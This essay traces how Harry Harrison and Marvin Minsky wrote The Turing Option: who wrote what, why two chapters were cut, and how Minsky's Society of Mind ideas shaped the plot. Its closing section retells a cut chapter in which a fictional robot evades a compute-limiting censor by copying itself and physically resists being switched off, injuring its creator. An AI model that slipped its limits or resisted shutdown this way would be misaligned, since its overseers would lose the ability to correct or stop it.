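# How Harry Harrison and Marvin Minsky came to write The Turing Option

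## The two authors and the origin of the novel

*The Turing Option* is a 1992 science fiction thriller about the building of the first machine with a humanlike mind. Its authors were Harry Harrison (1925–2012), an American novelist who had worked in science fiction for four decades, and Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a founder of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Minsky wrote no other science fiction novel, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Minsky, Marvin*. The novel grew out of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, a theory of how thinking arises from many simple processes. Nearly everything known about how that theory became a thriller comes from Minsky himself. The main source is a short note by Minsky (1992), which he put online with two chapters that are not in the published novel. While still writing the novel, he also discussed it with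 the music researcher Otto Laske for *A Conversation with Marvin Minsky* (1991).

### Harrison and Minsky before the novel

Harrison started as a commercial artist around 1946, drew for comic books and science fiction magazines, and turned to writing partly by accident. In an autobiographical essay, Harrison (1975) describes a throat infection that left him too ill to draw but still able to type. The story he wrote in bed sold for a hundred dollars and appeared in 1951. A few years later, on Capri, he got to know Dan Barry, the artist who had just started on the newspaper strip *Flash Gordon* and needed a writer. Harrison wrote the scripts for ten years, and the income almost covered his family's basic living costs while he established himself as a novelist. His first novel, *Deathworld*, a fast adventure on a planet full of hostile creatures, ran as a magazine serial in 1960.

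*Make Room! Make Room!* (1966) is more relevant to Harrison's partnership with Minsky. It is set in an overcrowded New York in 1999, and Hollywood adapted it as the film *Soylent Green*. Harrison spent five years preparing it. He wanted a future so close that his readers would live to see it, so he had to work out every detail of daily life. He consulted demographers and agronomists and read what he called "very thick books". *The Turing Option* also opens about thirty years after its publication date and also depends on a specialist's knowledge, but this time the specialist, Minsky, was the co-author.

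Harrison, too, had co-written books before. The SF Encyclopedia's *Harrison, Harry* lists earlier novels with Leon Stover, Gordon R. Dickson and Robert Sheckley, among others. He and Dickson had worked out the plot of their novel on camera, over lunch with the magazine editor John W. Campbell.

Minsky was known mainly as a scientist. According to the biographical note to Web of Stories' *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature*, an interview recorded in 2011, he founded MIT's AI laboratory in 1970 and invented the first neural network simulator and the first confocal scanning microscope. He had also advised Stanley Kubrick on whether a talking, sentient computer was plausible for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the interview, Minsky says he read very little except science and science fiction. Ordinary novels all seemed to him to tell the same story, in which some not very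 interesting people make a mistake and their lives get complicated.

Minsky knew science fiction writers personally, however. He names Isaac Asimov, Theodore Sturgeon, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke as friends and calls these people "my community"; Clarke lived for a while on the third floor of Minsky's house. In *The great people surrounding Marvin Minsky*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis remembers Heinlein among the guests at a NASA planning conference that Hillis attended through Minsky. A suggestion from a science fiction writer would therefore have reached Minsky through his normal social life. That he agreed to write a novel is a little more surprising, because he found novels interchangeable.

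### The Society of Mind

In *The Society of Mind*, which a bibliography at the UCI Library dates to 1986, Minsky tries to explain how intelligence can come from parts that have none. He calls these parts agents, mental processes so simple that none needs any thought. A group of agents that together do a job is an agency. One of the book's examples is a child stacking toy blocks. An agent that Minsky names Builder switches on three others: Begin, which chooses a place for the tower; Add, which puts on another block; and End, which stops the work when the tower is high enough. Add in turn switches on agents that find a block, get it and put it on top, and these rely on still smaller agents for seeing, grasping and moving the hand. Builder itself only turns other agents on and off, but considered together with all the agents under it, it is an agency that can build towers, though no single agent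 in it could.

In Minsky's theory, the parts of a mind can disagree. He told Laske that he liked to think of the mechanisms behind music as "like many different animals inside each brain". When a piece repeats itself, one part of the mind may be annoyed by the monotonous rhythm while others use the repetition as a framework for noticing small differences. He thought this variety evolved because our ancestors faced many kinds of practical problems, which led brains to develop hundreds of distinct regions that work on different principles. He thought psychologists were wrong to look for a handful of laws like those of physics. The theory is useful to a novelist because if a mind consists of parts, a character can lose some of them and another character can start repairing them.

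### The premise

At the start of the novel, the young Irish prodigy Brian Delaney is close to creating a true machine intelligence for a company named Megalobe when thieves steal his research and murder everyone else involved. A bullet destroys much of his brain. The neurosurgeon Erin Snaresbrook uses Delaney's own research to rebuild it, grafting in a computer and reconnecting the nerve pathways, which restores his memories up to the age of 14. The industrial spies are then hunted while Delaney discovers what he can do with a computer in his head. The chapters are dated from February 2023 to 2026, as the reader Nicholas Whyte noted on Goodreads. Kirkus Reviews (1992) found the plotting clichéd and melodramatic but credited the book with "some of the best extrapolation on the nature and creation of AI" in fiction. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Turing Option*, similarly found Minsky's ideas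 interesting but called the story around them a "murky, creaky thriller."

### The origin as Minsky tells it

"Harry and I were longtime friends," Minsky writes in the note. One day Harrison told him how much he liked the ideas in *The Society of Mind* and suggested that Minsky bring them to a larger audience by writing a more popular version as a novel. When Minsky answered that he did not have the right talents for that, Harrison offered to collaborate. They settled on a hero, a "mathematical super-hacker of the future" who creates the first humanlike AI, and agreed that Harrison would draft the action while Minsky supplied the technical material. Harrison's agent in New York then sold the plan to Warner Books.

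On this account, Warner bought a plan rather than a manuscript. The original conception was about a man who builds a mind, and it apparently did not include the grave brain injury that begins every summary of the finished novel and leaves the hero's own mind in need of rebuilding. Minsky writes that the idea for the injury emerged "over the next couple of years", after the sale.

No account by Harrison of these events has turned up, so Minsky is the only source for the proposal, his own reluctance and the offer to collaborate. There are reasons to believe him. The two missing chapters carry a copyright date of September 1992, which suggests that he was writing soon after publication, about a conversation only a few years old. His account also doesn't seem self-serving, since he credits Harrison with both the idea and the initiative. And it fits what he told Laske before the book came out,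 that the novel was "something I would not have tried to do alone".

Minsky's note is probably wrong about Harrison's earlier work on *Flash Gordon*, which it describes as "first taking over the illustrations, and later the text". Harrison describes Barry as the artist and himself as the writer, and in a convention interview with Tomlinson (2001) he again spoke only of scripts. Minsky had not witnessed this work, and he says Harrison had never mentioned it in all the time they had been friends. The error does little to undermine Minsky's report of a conversation in which he took part, but it is a reason not to rely on the note for exact detail.

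### When the conversation took place

Minsky does not give a date for the conversation or the sale. The publication dates below come from the bibliography on the Harry Harrison website, which also lists the early reviews.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | *The Society of Mind* appears | UCI Library |
| Undated | Harrison proposes a novel; his agent later sells the plan to Warner Books | Minsky |
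| 23 January 1991 | Minsky describes the novel as work in progress, set in 2023 | Laske |
| June 1992 | First reviews, in *Locus*, and *Kirkus Reviews* | Harry Harrison website |
| 25 August 1992 | Warner Books publishes the novel in New York | Harry Harrison website |
| 12 October 1992 | Viking publishes it in London | Harry Harrison website |

The conversation must have taken place before 23 January 1991. It almost certainly took place in 1986 or later, because Harrison was praising a book published that year and could only have read it earlier as a draft.

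Narrowing the date further means relying on Minsky's loose phrase "a couple of years". If the plot really took that long to develop after the sale, the sale is very unlikely to be later than 1990, because reviewers had the finished book by June 1992. The work was already well along by January 1991, when Minsky told Laske the year of the setting and said that the book was about ways to read out the contents of a person's brain and download them into more durable hardware. He also spoke of most of the plotting as something Harrison had already done. A sale in 1988 or 1989 fits this evidence comfortably, and would place the conversation in the same years or slightly earlier. But 1987 is also possible, and Minsky may have used "a couple of years" to describe the whole period of writing.

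Harrison's other work is of limited help in tracing the novel's origin. He finished his long Eden trilogy in 1988, which would have left him free for another large project, though he often worked on several books at once. The year-by-year chronology on the Harry Harrison website lists publications and conventions for every year from 1985 to 1990, but does not mention Minsky or a contract with Warner.

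### How the two men met

Minsky calls Harrison a longtime friend but doesn't say how long they had been friends or how the friendship began. He adds that he had admired Harrison's work for at least twenty years. Counting back from the late 1980s, he was reading Harrison by the late 1960s, shortly after *Make Room! Make Room!* came out, but this doesn't establish when the two met.

Harrison's recollections do not fill the gap. His 1975 essay names about thirty writers and editors from the Hydra Club, his circle of science fiction professionals in New York around 1950, but does not mention Minsky. Neither does the 2001 interview, which goes straight from the film of *Make Room! Make Room!* to the Eden books. His memoir was published in 2014, after his death. According to Dusk Before the Dawn's *Review of HARRY HARRISON, HARRY HARRISON* (2014), its narrative "sputters to a halt around the 1970s",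 with only brief vignettes for the later decades, which the reviewer attributes to Harrison's illnesses. The book also contains essays on subjects including Campbell, Esperanto, Russia and *West of Eden*, but the review lists none on *The Turing Option*.

Isaac Asimov is the strongest candidate for having introduced Harrison and Minsky. He was one of the Hydra Club writers in Harrison's essay, and in 2001 Harrison still called him "an old friend". Minsky says that Asimov lived not far away and became his friend too. The note on the missing chapters also connects the three men. In it, Minsky writes that "we wanted to show Isaac the chapter drafts" because they dealt with problems Asimov had explored in his robot stories, but that Asimov was by then too ill to bother. Sturgeon, who is also on both men's lists of friends, could have introduced them instead, or they could have met at a convention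 Harrison attended. Minsky himself might not have remembered how they met. In the 2011 interview, he does not mention Harrison and says he has forgotten how he met Sturgeon, Heinlein and Clarke.

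## Who wrote what, and what each man said about it

Minsky described how he and Harrison divided the work at least twice, once while they were still writing and once after publication. He said that Harrison drafted the action and that he himself supplied the technical material. His accounts agree on this main point but don't make clear who wrote the sentences in the finished book. The chapters Minsky put online show that he wrote much more than technical notes.

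### Minsky's two descriptions

Minsky told Laske in a January 1991 interview that "Harry did most of the plotting and invention of characters." His own part was to invent the brain science and AI technology of the next century. In a note written after publication, Minsky says the two men agreed on much the same split before they began. The interview is probably the better guide to how they worked, because Minsky was describing a job still in progress. He also gave Harrison more credit in the interview, for the characters as well as the plot.

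But he said "most", so some of the plot and characters may be Minsky's. It is hard to tell which man thought of the story's main event, the shooting that injures the hero's brain. Minsky writes only that the idea of the brain injury "emerged". A shooting sounds like something Harrison would contribute, but the injury was useful mainly because it gave them a reason to explain Minsky's theory. Either man could have thought of it, or they could have arrived at it in conversation.

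In the note, Minsky also describes the two chapters as "part of the text that I wrote" that did not reach the final book, and says he plans to put "the rest of that material" into another book. "The rest" could mean further drafts that have never appeared, or just the ideas behind the two chapters. Either way, he drafted scenes for the novel, which he doesn't mention in either of his descriptions of how he and Harrison divided the work. How much of his prose stayed in the published text is unknown.

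Minsky seems to have preferred writing fiction with a novelist. Apart from *The Turing Option*, the SF Encyclopedia mentions a very short story he wrote with David Gerrold.

### Minsky as a writer of scenes

The two missing chapters, in which Brian Delaney repeatedly repairs his robot, consist almost entirely of dialogue. They have jokes and scene breaks, and in one scene the robot draws blood. When a supervising program inside the robot makes ninety-nine copies of itself, Delaney's friend Benicoff calls it "a typically self-serving bureaucracy". Minsky also describes what his characters think and feel, as a novelist would. The neurosurgeon Snaresbrook feels first "flimflammed" and then "thoroughly bamboozled" as she questions the robot about its motives. Minsky gives Benicoff an "ancient Rolex" to look at when it is time to go home.

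Each deleted chapter carries a copyright line in Minsky's name alone. That doesn't prove he wrote the chapters by himself, but other evidence supports it. The text is plainly a working draft, with missing words, leftover typesetting codes, and a sentence that breaks off halfway and starts again in different words. Harrison had been a professional writer for forty years, and an editor for some of them, so it seems unlikely that he had gone over these pages. He doesn't appear to have objected to Minsky releasing them, since the links page of the Harry Harrison website sends readers to Minsky's homepage for them.

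The scenes still use the characters of the thriller Harrison was plotting and refer to the robbery at Megalobe, but they do not advance the investigation. The robot announces that it has discovered something about the crime, then erases the discovery before telling anyone what it was. An editor could therefore remove the chapters and the crime plot would still be complete. This fits Minsky's statement that the plotting was mostly Harrison's.

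Harrison also had his own ideas about robots. At the Octocon convention in 2001, he told Tomlinson and the audience about a story he had written for an anthology in honour of Isaac Asimov. He said Asimov's three laws of robotics were "about making robots slaves", so he had added a fourth law to free them. In Minsky's draft, Delaney refuses to make the robot's goals permanent because that would turn it into "just another robot-slave". This similarity is a reason to doubt that all the thinking about machines came from Minsky and that Harrison contributed only the chase scenes, though the phrase is too common to show who influenced whom.

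Reviewers mostly divided the credit according to the two men's reputations. The *Los Angeles Times* review (1992), headlined "Novel Owes More to Science Than to Art", found the characters flat and the style pedestrian, but thought the book worth contemplating because Minsky understood what was technologically possible. This is reasonable criticism, but it is nearly worthless as evidence of authorship, because reviewers had no way of telling whether Minsky had written the flat characters or pedestrian paragraphs himself.

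### Harrison's silence

No statement by Harrison about the novel's origin or how it was written has turned up. His published answers to readers do not mention Minsky. The online excerpts from Locus' *Harry Harrison* (2006) include nothing from him on the subject, and the magazine's introduction calls his co-author "Martin Minsky".

The nearest thing to a joint statement is the book's dedication, which the Harry Harrison website reproduces: "For Julie, Margaret and Henry: Moira and Todd – A story of your tomorrow." Julie, Margaret and Henry are Minsky's children, and Moira and Todd are Harrison's.

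In a 2009 biography, Tomlinson, Harrison's bibliographer, puts *The Turing Option* among the serious novels for which Harrison drew on extensive research. Harrison may have studied AI himself, but the research could equally have been conversations with Minsky, since the same list includes *West of Eden* (1984), and much of the research for that book consisted of talking to experts.

### How Harrison had worked with experts before

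The closest precedent is *Stonehenge* (1972), which Harrison wrote with Leon Stover, an anthropologist at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Stover believed that the monument had been a place for electing kings, not an astronomical computer, as a popular theory held. According to the Harry Harrison website, Stover explored the idea in the novel years before he published it in an academic book. The two men wrote in their authors' note that they wanted to entertain as a means to "a serious pedagogical end". They wrote the last lines first, about how a dagger came to be carved on one of the stones, and plotted everything else towards them. Stover later said that the book had "theory as hero" and that Harrison's adventure story gave the theory life.

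Harrison's proposal to Minsky followed the same pattern. Minsky's account of it is more believable because Harrison had already helped turn one scholar's theory into a novel.

Harrison consulted experts for *West of Eden*, set in a world where the dinosaurs never died out, but he wrote the novel alone. In a 2001 interview on the Harry Harrison website, he describes spending about a year on preparation and writing 30,000 words of notes before he thought about the plot. When he got stuck, he telephoned the biologist Jack Cohen. His intelligent reptiles used living creatures instead of machines, and one night he needed to know whether they could do biology without a centrifuge, because no animal could spin like one. Cohen said no. Harrison asked whether there was another way to separate substances. Cohen conceded that fraction columns would work, though very slowly, and Harrison said he didn't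 care how slow it was.

Harrison could also overrule an expert. Stover, advising on *West of Eden*, insisted that no society could exist without fire, and the two "fought and fought and fought". Then Harrison read about a boa constrictor that had wrapped itself around a heating tube and burned to death, apparently without feeling the heat as pain. He took this as support for a species that knew nothing of fire, and gave his reptiles none. This is Harrison's account, and Stover might have told it differently. Still, it shows that Harrison treated specialist knowledge as material for a story and would argue with a specialist whose objections got in the way of it. He does not name Minsky among his experts in the interview, but the questions were about that book, so the omission means little.

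Harrison and Gordon R. Dickson shared the plotting itself. Dickson wanted to write a science fiction novel modelled on the film *Lifeboat*, and Harrison had suggested that the University of Kansas film one of John W. Campbell's working lunches for a course. At the lunch, Campbell opened by saying that it couldn't be done. The two writers proposed one development after another while he called them impossible, and by the end, as Harrison told Tomlinson, "we built the whole plot on camera". Campbell died before the film came out, and Harrison and Dickson felt honour-bound to write the book.

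Harrison was thus used to working out plots with other people and hearing their objections as he went. He told Tomlinson (1999) that Campbell once answered his outline for *Deathworld* with a six-page letter of suggestions. We do not know whether he and Minsky ever built scenes together in this way. Minsky's statements are consistent with long sessions of joint plotting, but also with the two men writing separately and exchanging drafts.

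### The decision to cut

Harrison and Brian Thomsen, the editor at Warner, thought Minsky's two chapters would slow the story down too much. Minsky "firmly disagreed" but lost the argument. He said only one thing about how the decision was made, that "a co-author does not have complete control". The argument probably took place in 1991 or early 1992, between the Laske interview and the first reviews.

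Minsky could not prevent the cut, even though the chapters dealt with building an artificial mind, the subject on which he was the authority. Harrison, an experienced novelist, and Thomsen, the publisher's editor, overruled him on a question of pace. Because they agreed, it is unclear which of them could have forced the cut alone.

The cut was typical of Harrison. Asked in 2001 how he kept research from overwhelming a story, he said, "Leave stuff out, never jam it in", so long as the reader senses that the author knows it all. Tomlinson told Sable (*Interview about Harry Harrison website*, 2021) that Harrison also thought the comic-strip versions of his novels followed the originals too closely and should have cut more to keep the plot moving.

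The British publisher of Harrison's earlier book *Stonehenge* had also cut it, from 110,000 words to 80,000, and Harrison reluctantly agreed, according to a Harlan Ellison review quoted on the Harry Harrison website. About ten years later, he and Stover recreated the missing material from their notes and published the full version. The website's bibliography lists paperbacks and translations of *The Turing Option*, but no edition that it describes as restored.

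The book Warner published still covers some of what the missing chapters discussed. Minsky tells readers who want to insert the chapters to first delete a passage about Freud at the end of chapter 24. Freud's ideas are also central to the longer missing chapter, where Delaney hears of him for the first time, so the published passage looks like a shorter treatment of the same subject. Either author could have written it. If it was a replacement, the decision was partly to condense Minsky's material, not just to cut it.

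By the time he wrote the note, Minsky had decided that Harrison and Thomsen were "thoroughly right". He probably wrote it soon after publication, so he cannot have resisted for long. He gives no reason for changing his mind, but he had already stated a principle that counts against the chapters. Comparing music with stories in the Laske interview, he said that a story must not have too much "irrelevant material, and pointless excursions", and that far more repetition is acceptable in music. In his chapters, Delaney repeatedly fixes the robot, only for it to fail in a new way. The chapters also do not advance the investigation. Minsky still hoped to use the material in a book on what Asimov had called "robopsychology".

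Readers may still have lost something. Clive Davidson, reviewing the novel for the *Guardian* in March 1993, found the ease with which Delaney builds the robot's intelligence "too glib to be quite credible". He added that this was not Minsky's fault, because Harrison and the publisher had cut two chapters on that subject. The complaint about the robot is Davidson's own, but his account of the cuts matches Minsky's note so closely that he probably got it from Minsky. It is therefore hardly independent evidence of the decision.

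Eric Korn, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, had the opposite complaint, that explanations of office gadgets such as the "languaphone" and the "voicefax" kept holding up the action. Judging by these two reviews, which the Harry Harrison website excerpts, Harrison and Thomsen were right that the book needed to move faster, but they might have done better to cut the gadget explanations first.

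## How Minsky's theory of mind was turned into a story

In his note, Minsky credits the brain injury of the hero, Brian Delaney, with making it possible to fit the theory into a thriller. He writes that it let him and Harrison explain the computational part "in the context of repairing Brian's brain", and the psychological part through the rebuilding of Delaney's childhood memories. The injury is also useful in a way Minsky doesn't mention. Because it destroys Delaney's knowledge of his own invention, he has to relearn how to build a mind, and the reader can learn along with him.

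### The repair

*La utopía de Turing*, by the Costa Rican philologist Peggy von Mayer Chaves (2007), gives the most detailed account of the surgery and quotes the Spanish translation at length. Page numbers below refer to that translation unless otherwise stated.

The bullet has cut bundles of nerve fibres that connect the parts of Delaney's cortex with each other and with the midbrain. Snaresbrook, the surgeon, explains that memory lies in the arrangement of the connections, not in the cells or fibres (p. 42). Delaney therefore has no mind for the moment, although much of its material has survived. She compares his brain to a box full of programs with no computer to run them.

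Snaresbrook first has to match each severed fibre with its old partner, using a parallel computer to identify and sort the candidates. A dead fibre leaves behind an empty tube through which a new one can grow, and she uses a protein to stimulate this growth. The novel dates that technique to the 1990s, almost the present for its first readers.

Where the damage is total, she bridges the gap with chips called PNEPs, or programmable neural electron pathway devices. Each has its own shape to fit the surface of the brain. The *Los Angeles Times* quotes a line from the novel, "It was like combining surgery with solving a jigsaw puzzle." A coating of living embryonic nerve cells grows out from each chip to meet the nerve endings, and the chip can then route a signal from one part of the brain to the fibre that leads to another. Harrison and Minsky avoid the controversy over embryonic tissue by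 inventing a new Pope who allows this kind of research.

With the chips in place, Snaresbrook still has to find out which signals belong together. An outside computer, linked to the chips by optical fibres, searches for separated areas that deal with the same memory or concept and opens an electronic path between them. Later, a computer implanted in Delaney's head takes over. This "CM-9" has 128 million small processors and runs on sugar from his blood. Its name probably refers to the Connection Machine, the parallel computer that Minsky's friend Danny Hillis designed.

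Snaresbrook repairs Delaney's mind in the order it developed, starting from infancy, because in the novel later ideas can't start working again until the earlier ones beneath them are running. This joins the two halves of Minsky's plan into one story. She reconnects almost a million fibres, and Delaney, who is in his early twenties, recovers many of his memories up to the age of 14. She replaces some of the concepts he has lost with ones from CYC-9, a database of common sense. CYC was a real project, led by the AI researcher Doug Lenat in Texas.

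Everything Delaney did as an adult is gone, including the design of his robot, Robin-1. He realizes that a copy of his files may survive on a computer in his father's laboratory in Mexico. He travels there under guard, and two agents die in an ambush on the journey. At the laboratory he proves his identity with a tissue test and copies the files. He then builds a second AI from his own notes. This is a little less heroic but more believable than the summary in the *Los Angeles Times*, in which he simply has to rethink the research.

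### Minsky's own words in the novel

On page 93, the novel explains what Snaresbrook is trying to reconnect, in a short passage on agents and the intelligence that arises from their societies. Minsky had written almost the same sentences, in the same order, in the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*. One small difference is that Minsky's agents join "in certain very special ways", while those in the Spanish edition of the novel join in "very social" ways.

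At least one passage of the published novel therefore comes from Minsky's prose, whichever man typed it. The passage also shows Harrison and Minsky's simplest way of turning the theory into fiction, which was to give a paragraph of it to a doctor who needed to use it.

### Four mechanisms

Some of the theory's more specific mechanisms also got into the book. The only evidence of others is in the cut chapters.

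A **K-line** is Minsky's proposed unit of memory. *K-Lines*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, describes it as a wirelike structure that attaches to whichever agents are active when a person solves a problem or has a good idea. Activating the K-line later arouses the same agents and brings back a similar state of mind. One illustration came from Kenneth Haase, an MIT student. If you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, you will leave paint on every tool you use, and next time you can start by collecting the red ones. Minsky had already published the theory in a journal article, *K‐Lines* (1980), which describes the recovered state as only partial. *Re-membering*, another section of the book, adds that the old agents wake up among those already working on the current problem, and that the two groups may cooperate or conflict.

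K-lines are very probably in the published novel. On page 266 of the Spanish translation, Snaresbrook activates all of Delaney's "líneas de circuitos y nemes" ("lines of circuits and nemes") to record the emotional value attached to each. The cut chapters describe the same plan with the phrase "K-lines and nemes", so the translator seems to have expanded an unfamiliar term. The *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind* describes nemes as agents whose activity sets the context in which an agency works. The novel introduces them much earlier, in a scene that a Goodreads reader quotes. Delaney's father has invented a programming language that draws on millions of fragments of common sense, and Delaney asks how it selects which ones to use. His father's answer begins, "By using special connection agents called nemes."

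The surgery also resembles the K-line theory. Snaresbrook restores the links that let the right parts of Delaney's brain become active together, rather than looking for a stored record of his tenth birthday.

A **B-brain** is a part of the mind that watches another part. In *B-Brains*, Minsky divides a brain into an A-brain, which is connected to the outside world, and a B-brain, which is connected only to the A-brain and can observe and influence it. If the A-brain keeps repeating itself, for instance, the B-brain can make it do something else.

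The published novel has this idea in chapter 24, where Delaney decides that his robot needs a "submind that can maintain a measure of control". Minsky quotes those words, from page 244 of the Warner edition, in his instructions for inserting the cut chapters. Von Mayer Chaves adds that the submind must stay alert without the rest of the mind knowing what is going on, which Minsky's basic definition doesn't require. The B-brain speaks in its own voice in the cut chapters, but the published book may not use the term "B-brain", which never appears in von Mayer Chaves's article.

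A **difference-engine** is a problem solver, which the robot describes most clearly in the second cut chapter. It describes a problem as a future condition to achieve, lists the differences between that condition and the present state, and removes them one by one. It puts any it can't yet remove on a list for later. If the goal is a painted room, the difference is the area still unpainted, and progress means making that area smaller. In the same chapter, the robot uses this mechanism to argue that it can solve hard problems without any drive or ambition.

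There is no comparable evidence that the published novel includes the difference-engine. Neither von Mayer Chaves nor the reviewers mention one, and Delaney doesn't need it for his lecture on AI in chapter 1, where he says his program is new because it can learn new ways to learn.

A **censor** blocks a thought or action before it takes effect. Minsky worked on the idea in a 1980 paper about jokes. According to MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography*, the paper links humour to how people recognise and suppress "ineffective or destructive thought processes". In the cut chapters, Delaney installs a censor to stop any high-level program from using more than one percent of the robot's time.

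The nearest thing to a censor in the published novel is the superego, Freud's name for the part of the mind that holds a person to moral standards. Snaresbrook records how Delaney sees himself, then adds his ideal self, the person he ought to be according to his superego. Delaney passes the result to the robot directly from the computer in his head. This match is weaker than the one between the submind and the B-brain, because an ideal gives the robot a standard to compare itself with, while a censor stops it from doing something. Von Mayer Chaves does not say whether the robot's superego can do that.

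This transfer is also the part of the plot closest to the book Minsky had described to Laske, about reading out a brain and moving its contents to sturdier hardware. Nobody in the finished story does this completely. Delaney stays in his body with a computer added, and the robot gets a copy of some of his values. The robot, by then called Sven, is the one that insists on a backup of everything it knows. The plot may still have been changing when Minsky spoke to Laske, or he may have been describing the general idea rather than the story.

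### Putting the theory into conversation

Harrison and Minsky explain much of the science in dialogue, with mixed results. They do it fairly well in the sample of chapter 1 on BingeBooks. Beckworth, the chairman of Megalobe, takes a video call from his broker in Tokyo, and the man's face freezes on the screen for an instant. Some pages later, Delaney explains that this happens because the translating telephone, or languaphone, sometimes has to wait for the rest of a sentence before it can determine what a word means. He then asks Beckworth how he understands the word "dog". Beckworth says that he just does, and Delaney replies that this is the first problem in the study of artificial intelligence, because a computer may need thousands of millions of computations to do the same thing.

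The languaphone is one of the office gadgets that Eric Korn complained about in the *Times Literary Supplement*, but in this scene, at least, it has a purpose. It shows a reader who knows nothing about AI how much work goes into an act of understanding that feels instant, and it introduces the difference between a program that corrects its mistakes and one that improves its own way of learning.

But the method is obvious. Beckworth admits that he knows "nothing at all" about the field, and then receives a lecture on it. The Goodreads reader who quotes the passage on nemes says that Minsky's paragraphs usually follow "a Harry Harrison trigger question" from one of the characters. That reader is guessing at who wrote what, but the pattern does appear in chapter 1.

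The theory is livelier when a character objects to it. On page 203, Benicoff says that a mind must need a spirit at the centre of the head that understands what things mean. Delaney answers that a machine needs no such force, because each state is enough to bring about the next, and a spirit would only get in the way. Von Mayer Chaves connects this with a 1982 article in which Minsky rejects the idea of a single inner agent who does all our thinking. Delaney's devout stepmother believes that he is committing blasphemy, since machines have no souls. He replies, "I ask you if souls can learn." Unlike Beckworth, she has a reason to care about the answer.

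The novel conveys some of Minsky's ideas in only a few lines, without a lesson. In an extract that Street Tech (1998) reproduces, a computer's new memory system is "very much like human sleep", because it goes through the day's memories to settle conflicts and delete duplicates.

### How reviewers judged the combination

Most reviewers thought the science better than the story. Kirkus Reviews drew the sharpest contrast, with high praise for the extrapolation and none for the plotting. Publishers Weekly recommended the novel only to readers who would enjoy "a lecture enlivened by a plot line". The *Los Angeles Times* singled out the scenes inside Delaney's mind, as connections return and he finds himself an adult with an adolescent's memories. It called writing them a hard literary task and judged Harrison and Minsky "only partly successful". Korn found the book "overlong and carelessly written".

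The *Chicago Tribune* was warmer and called the novel "a fine example of collaboration". That phrase comes from the publisher's description at Open Road Media, which also quotes the *Washington Post* praising the "lucid and compelling manner" in which Harrison and Minsky present theories of how the brain organises information. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, and they can leave out criticism. The same page quotes the *Los Angeles Times* as saying "A fast moving plot", but in the full review the plot only "almost compensates" for the characters and the style. The *Tribune*'s praise may have been unreserved, but the blurb alone is not enough to tell.

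The physicist Jonathan Thornburg (1995), in *Review of Harrison & Minsky*, liked the writing more than newspaper reviewers did and stayed up past midnight with the book. He found its treatment of AI authoritative, but objected that Delaney works alone and nobody else in the world can follow him. Real discoveries nearly always have several groups close behind them, as Minsky surely knew. Thornburg also complained that Harrison and Minsky never explain the Turing test's role in AI, despite the book's title and a short preface called "The Turing Test".

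The thriller plot probably needed a lone genius. If a rival laboratory were six months behind, the thieves could wait, and nobody would need Delaney's memory back. The length of the surgery scenes is harder to excuse. Delaney's injury let the novel apply Minsky's theory to a patient, but it also kept him in hospital while the criminals got away. Nicholas Whyte, writing on Goodreads, found the surgery described in "immense and frankly excessive detail", and for much of the first half it gets more attention than the building of an AI.

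Readers also disagreed about the ending. The robot becomes steadily friendlier and more human while Delaney grows cold. After Sven dies protecting him, Delaney says that the attackers did kill Brian Delaney, and that he has some of that man's memories but is not him (p. 426). Kirkus called this a "difficult and realistic resolution", and Korn took it as a warning to stop the machines before they get started. Thornburg objected that Harrison and Minsky never justify the divergence between the man and the machine. Von Mayer Chaves finds it odd that a character built on Minsky's ideas would mourn his humanity, if the self is only a useful fiction and he can program his own emotions. She notes that we do not know which author proposed the ending.

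Delaney's coldness needs more explanation than the plot gives it, but his claim to be someone else fits the theory quite well. Snaresbrook said at the start that his memories lay in the arrangement of the connections. She rebuilt that arrangement using chips and borrowed concepts, and nearly ten years of memory were missing, so he has some reason to doubt that he is the same man who was shot.

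## The two chapters that were left out

Minsky published the missing chapters with instructions for putting them back. He tells the reader to delete everything from the sentence about the submind on page 244 of the Warner edition to the end of chapter 24, then insert chapter 25B after chapter 25, at page 252. Chapter 26 starts as printed and breaks off at page 258 for chapter 26B. The deleted passage has to go because it discusses Freud, and in chapter 26B Delaney has never heard of him.

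The two chapters run from 19 June to 11 July 2024. Delaney spends the first week adding rules and supervisors to his robot, Robin, and nearly every repair causes the next breakdown.

### A few sheets of paper

Benicoff has run out of paper for his notes, so Delaney asks Robin to fetch a few sheets. Robin asks how many "a few" is and is told it means a number close to three or four. Robin then offers to bring 99, because four is close to five, five is nearly six, and so on. It stops at 99 only because it takes "few" to mean "not many" and has found an example of someone calling a hundred things many. Delaney concludes that Robin can define approximation well enough but doesn't know when to stop applying it.

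He tells the B-brain, the part of Robin's mind that watches the rest, to prevent repetition. Minsky had used this example in *The Society of Mind* to show how a B-brain can be useful, but here it goes wrong immediately. Robin sets off across the room, veers to the left and twists itself into stranger and stranger positions, because it now has to find a new way to take every step.

Delaney next adds a supervisor that allows repetition as long as it leads to progress. Robin needs common sense to judge progress. It has this in the CYC-9 database but never consults it, because Delaney has mistakenly given Robin's lowest-level goals top priority. He corrects this and adds a manager that will learn from experience how to rank Robin's goals. Robin then brings the paper.

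Soon afterwards Robin freezes again, confused by the word "believe" and by personal pronouns. This time it repairs itself. While the two men are at lunch, the B-brain builds a model of a human being and adjusts it to fit Delaney, using his personnel file. The model has less detail than its records of other people, such as Abraham Lincoln and James Bond, so it adds the data that Snaresbrook has downloaded from Delaney's brain. When the men return, Robin can tell them where they had lunch.

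### The chess game

Robin challenges Benicoff to a game of chess and agrees to play as a beginner who knows only the rules. After Benicoff makes the first move, Robin reaches towards the board and stops. It is studying a position twenty moves ahead in which it has already lost both knights and a rook. The new manager has given its own work top priority, so Robin spends nearly all its time thinking about priorities.

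Delaney installs a censor that limits every high-level agent to one percent of Robin's time. The manager gets around it by making 99 copies of itself, each of which takes one percent. The B-brain then notices that the game has stopped and creates a new top-level goal of letting nothing interfere with chess. Robin then tries to imagine every possible obstacle instead of choosing a move.

Delaney reaches for the switch to turn Robin off, which makes him an obstacle too. Robin pushes him away with a hand made of thousands of tiny fingers, leaving rows of cuts on his arm. He tries again with a borrowed pen and succeeds. The records later show that Robin was trying to stop him the second time, but was so busy writing new self-defence programs that it moved too slowly for anyone to see.

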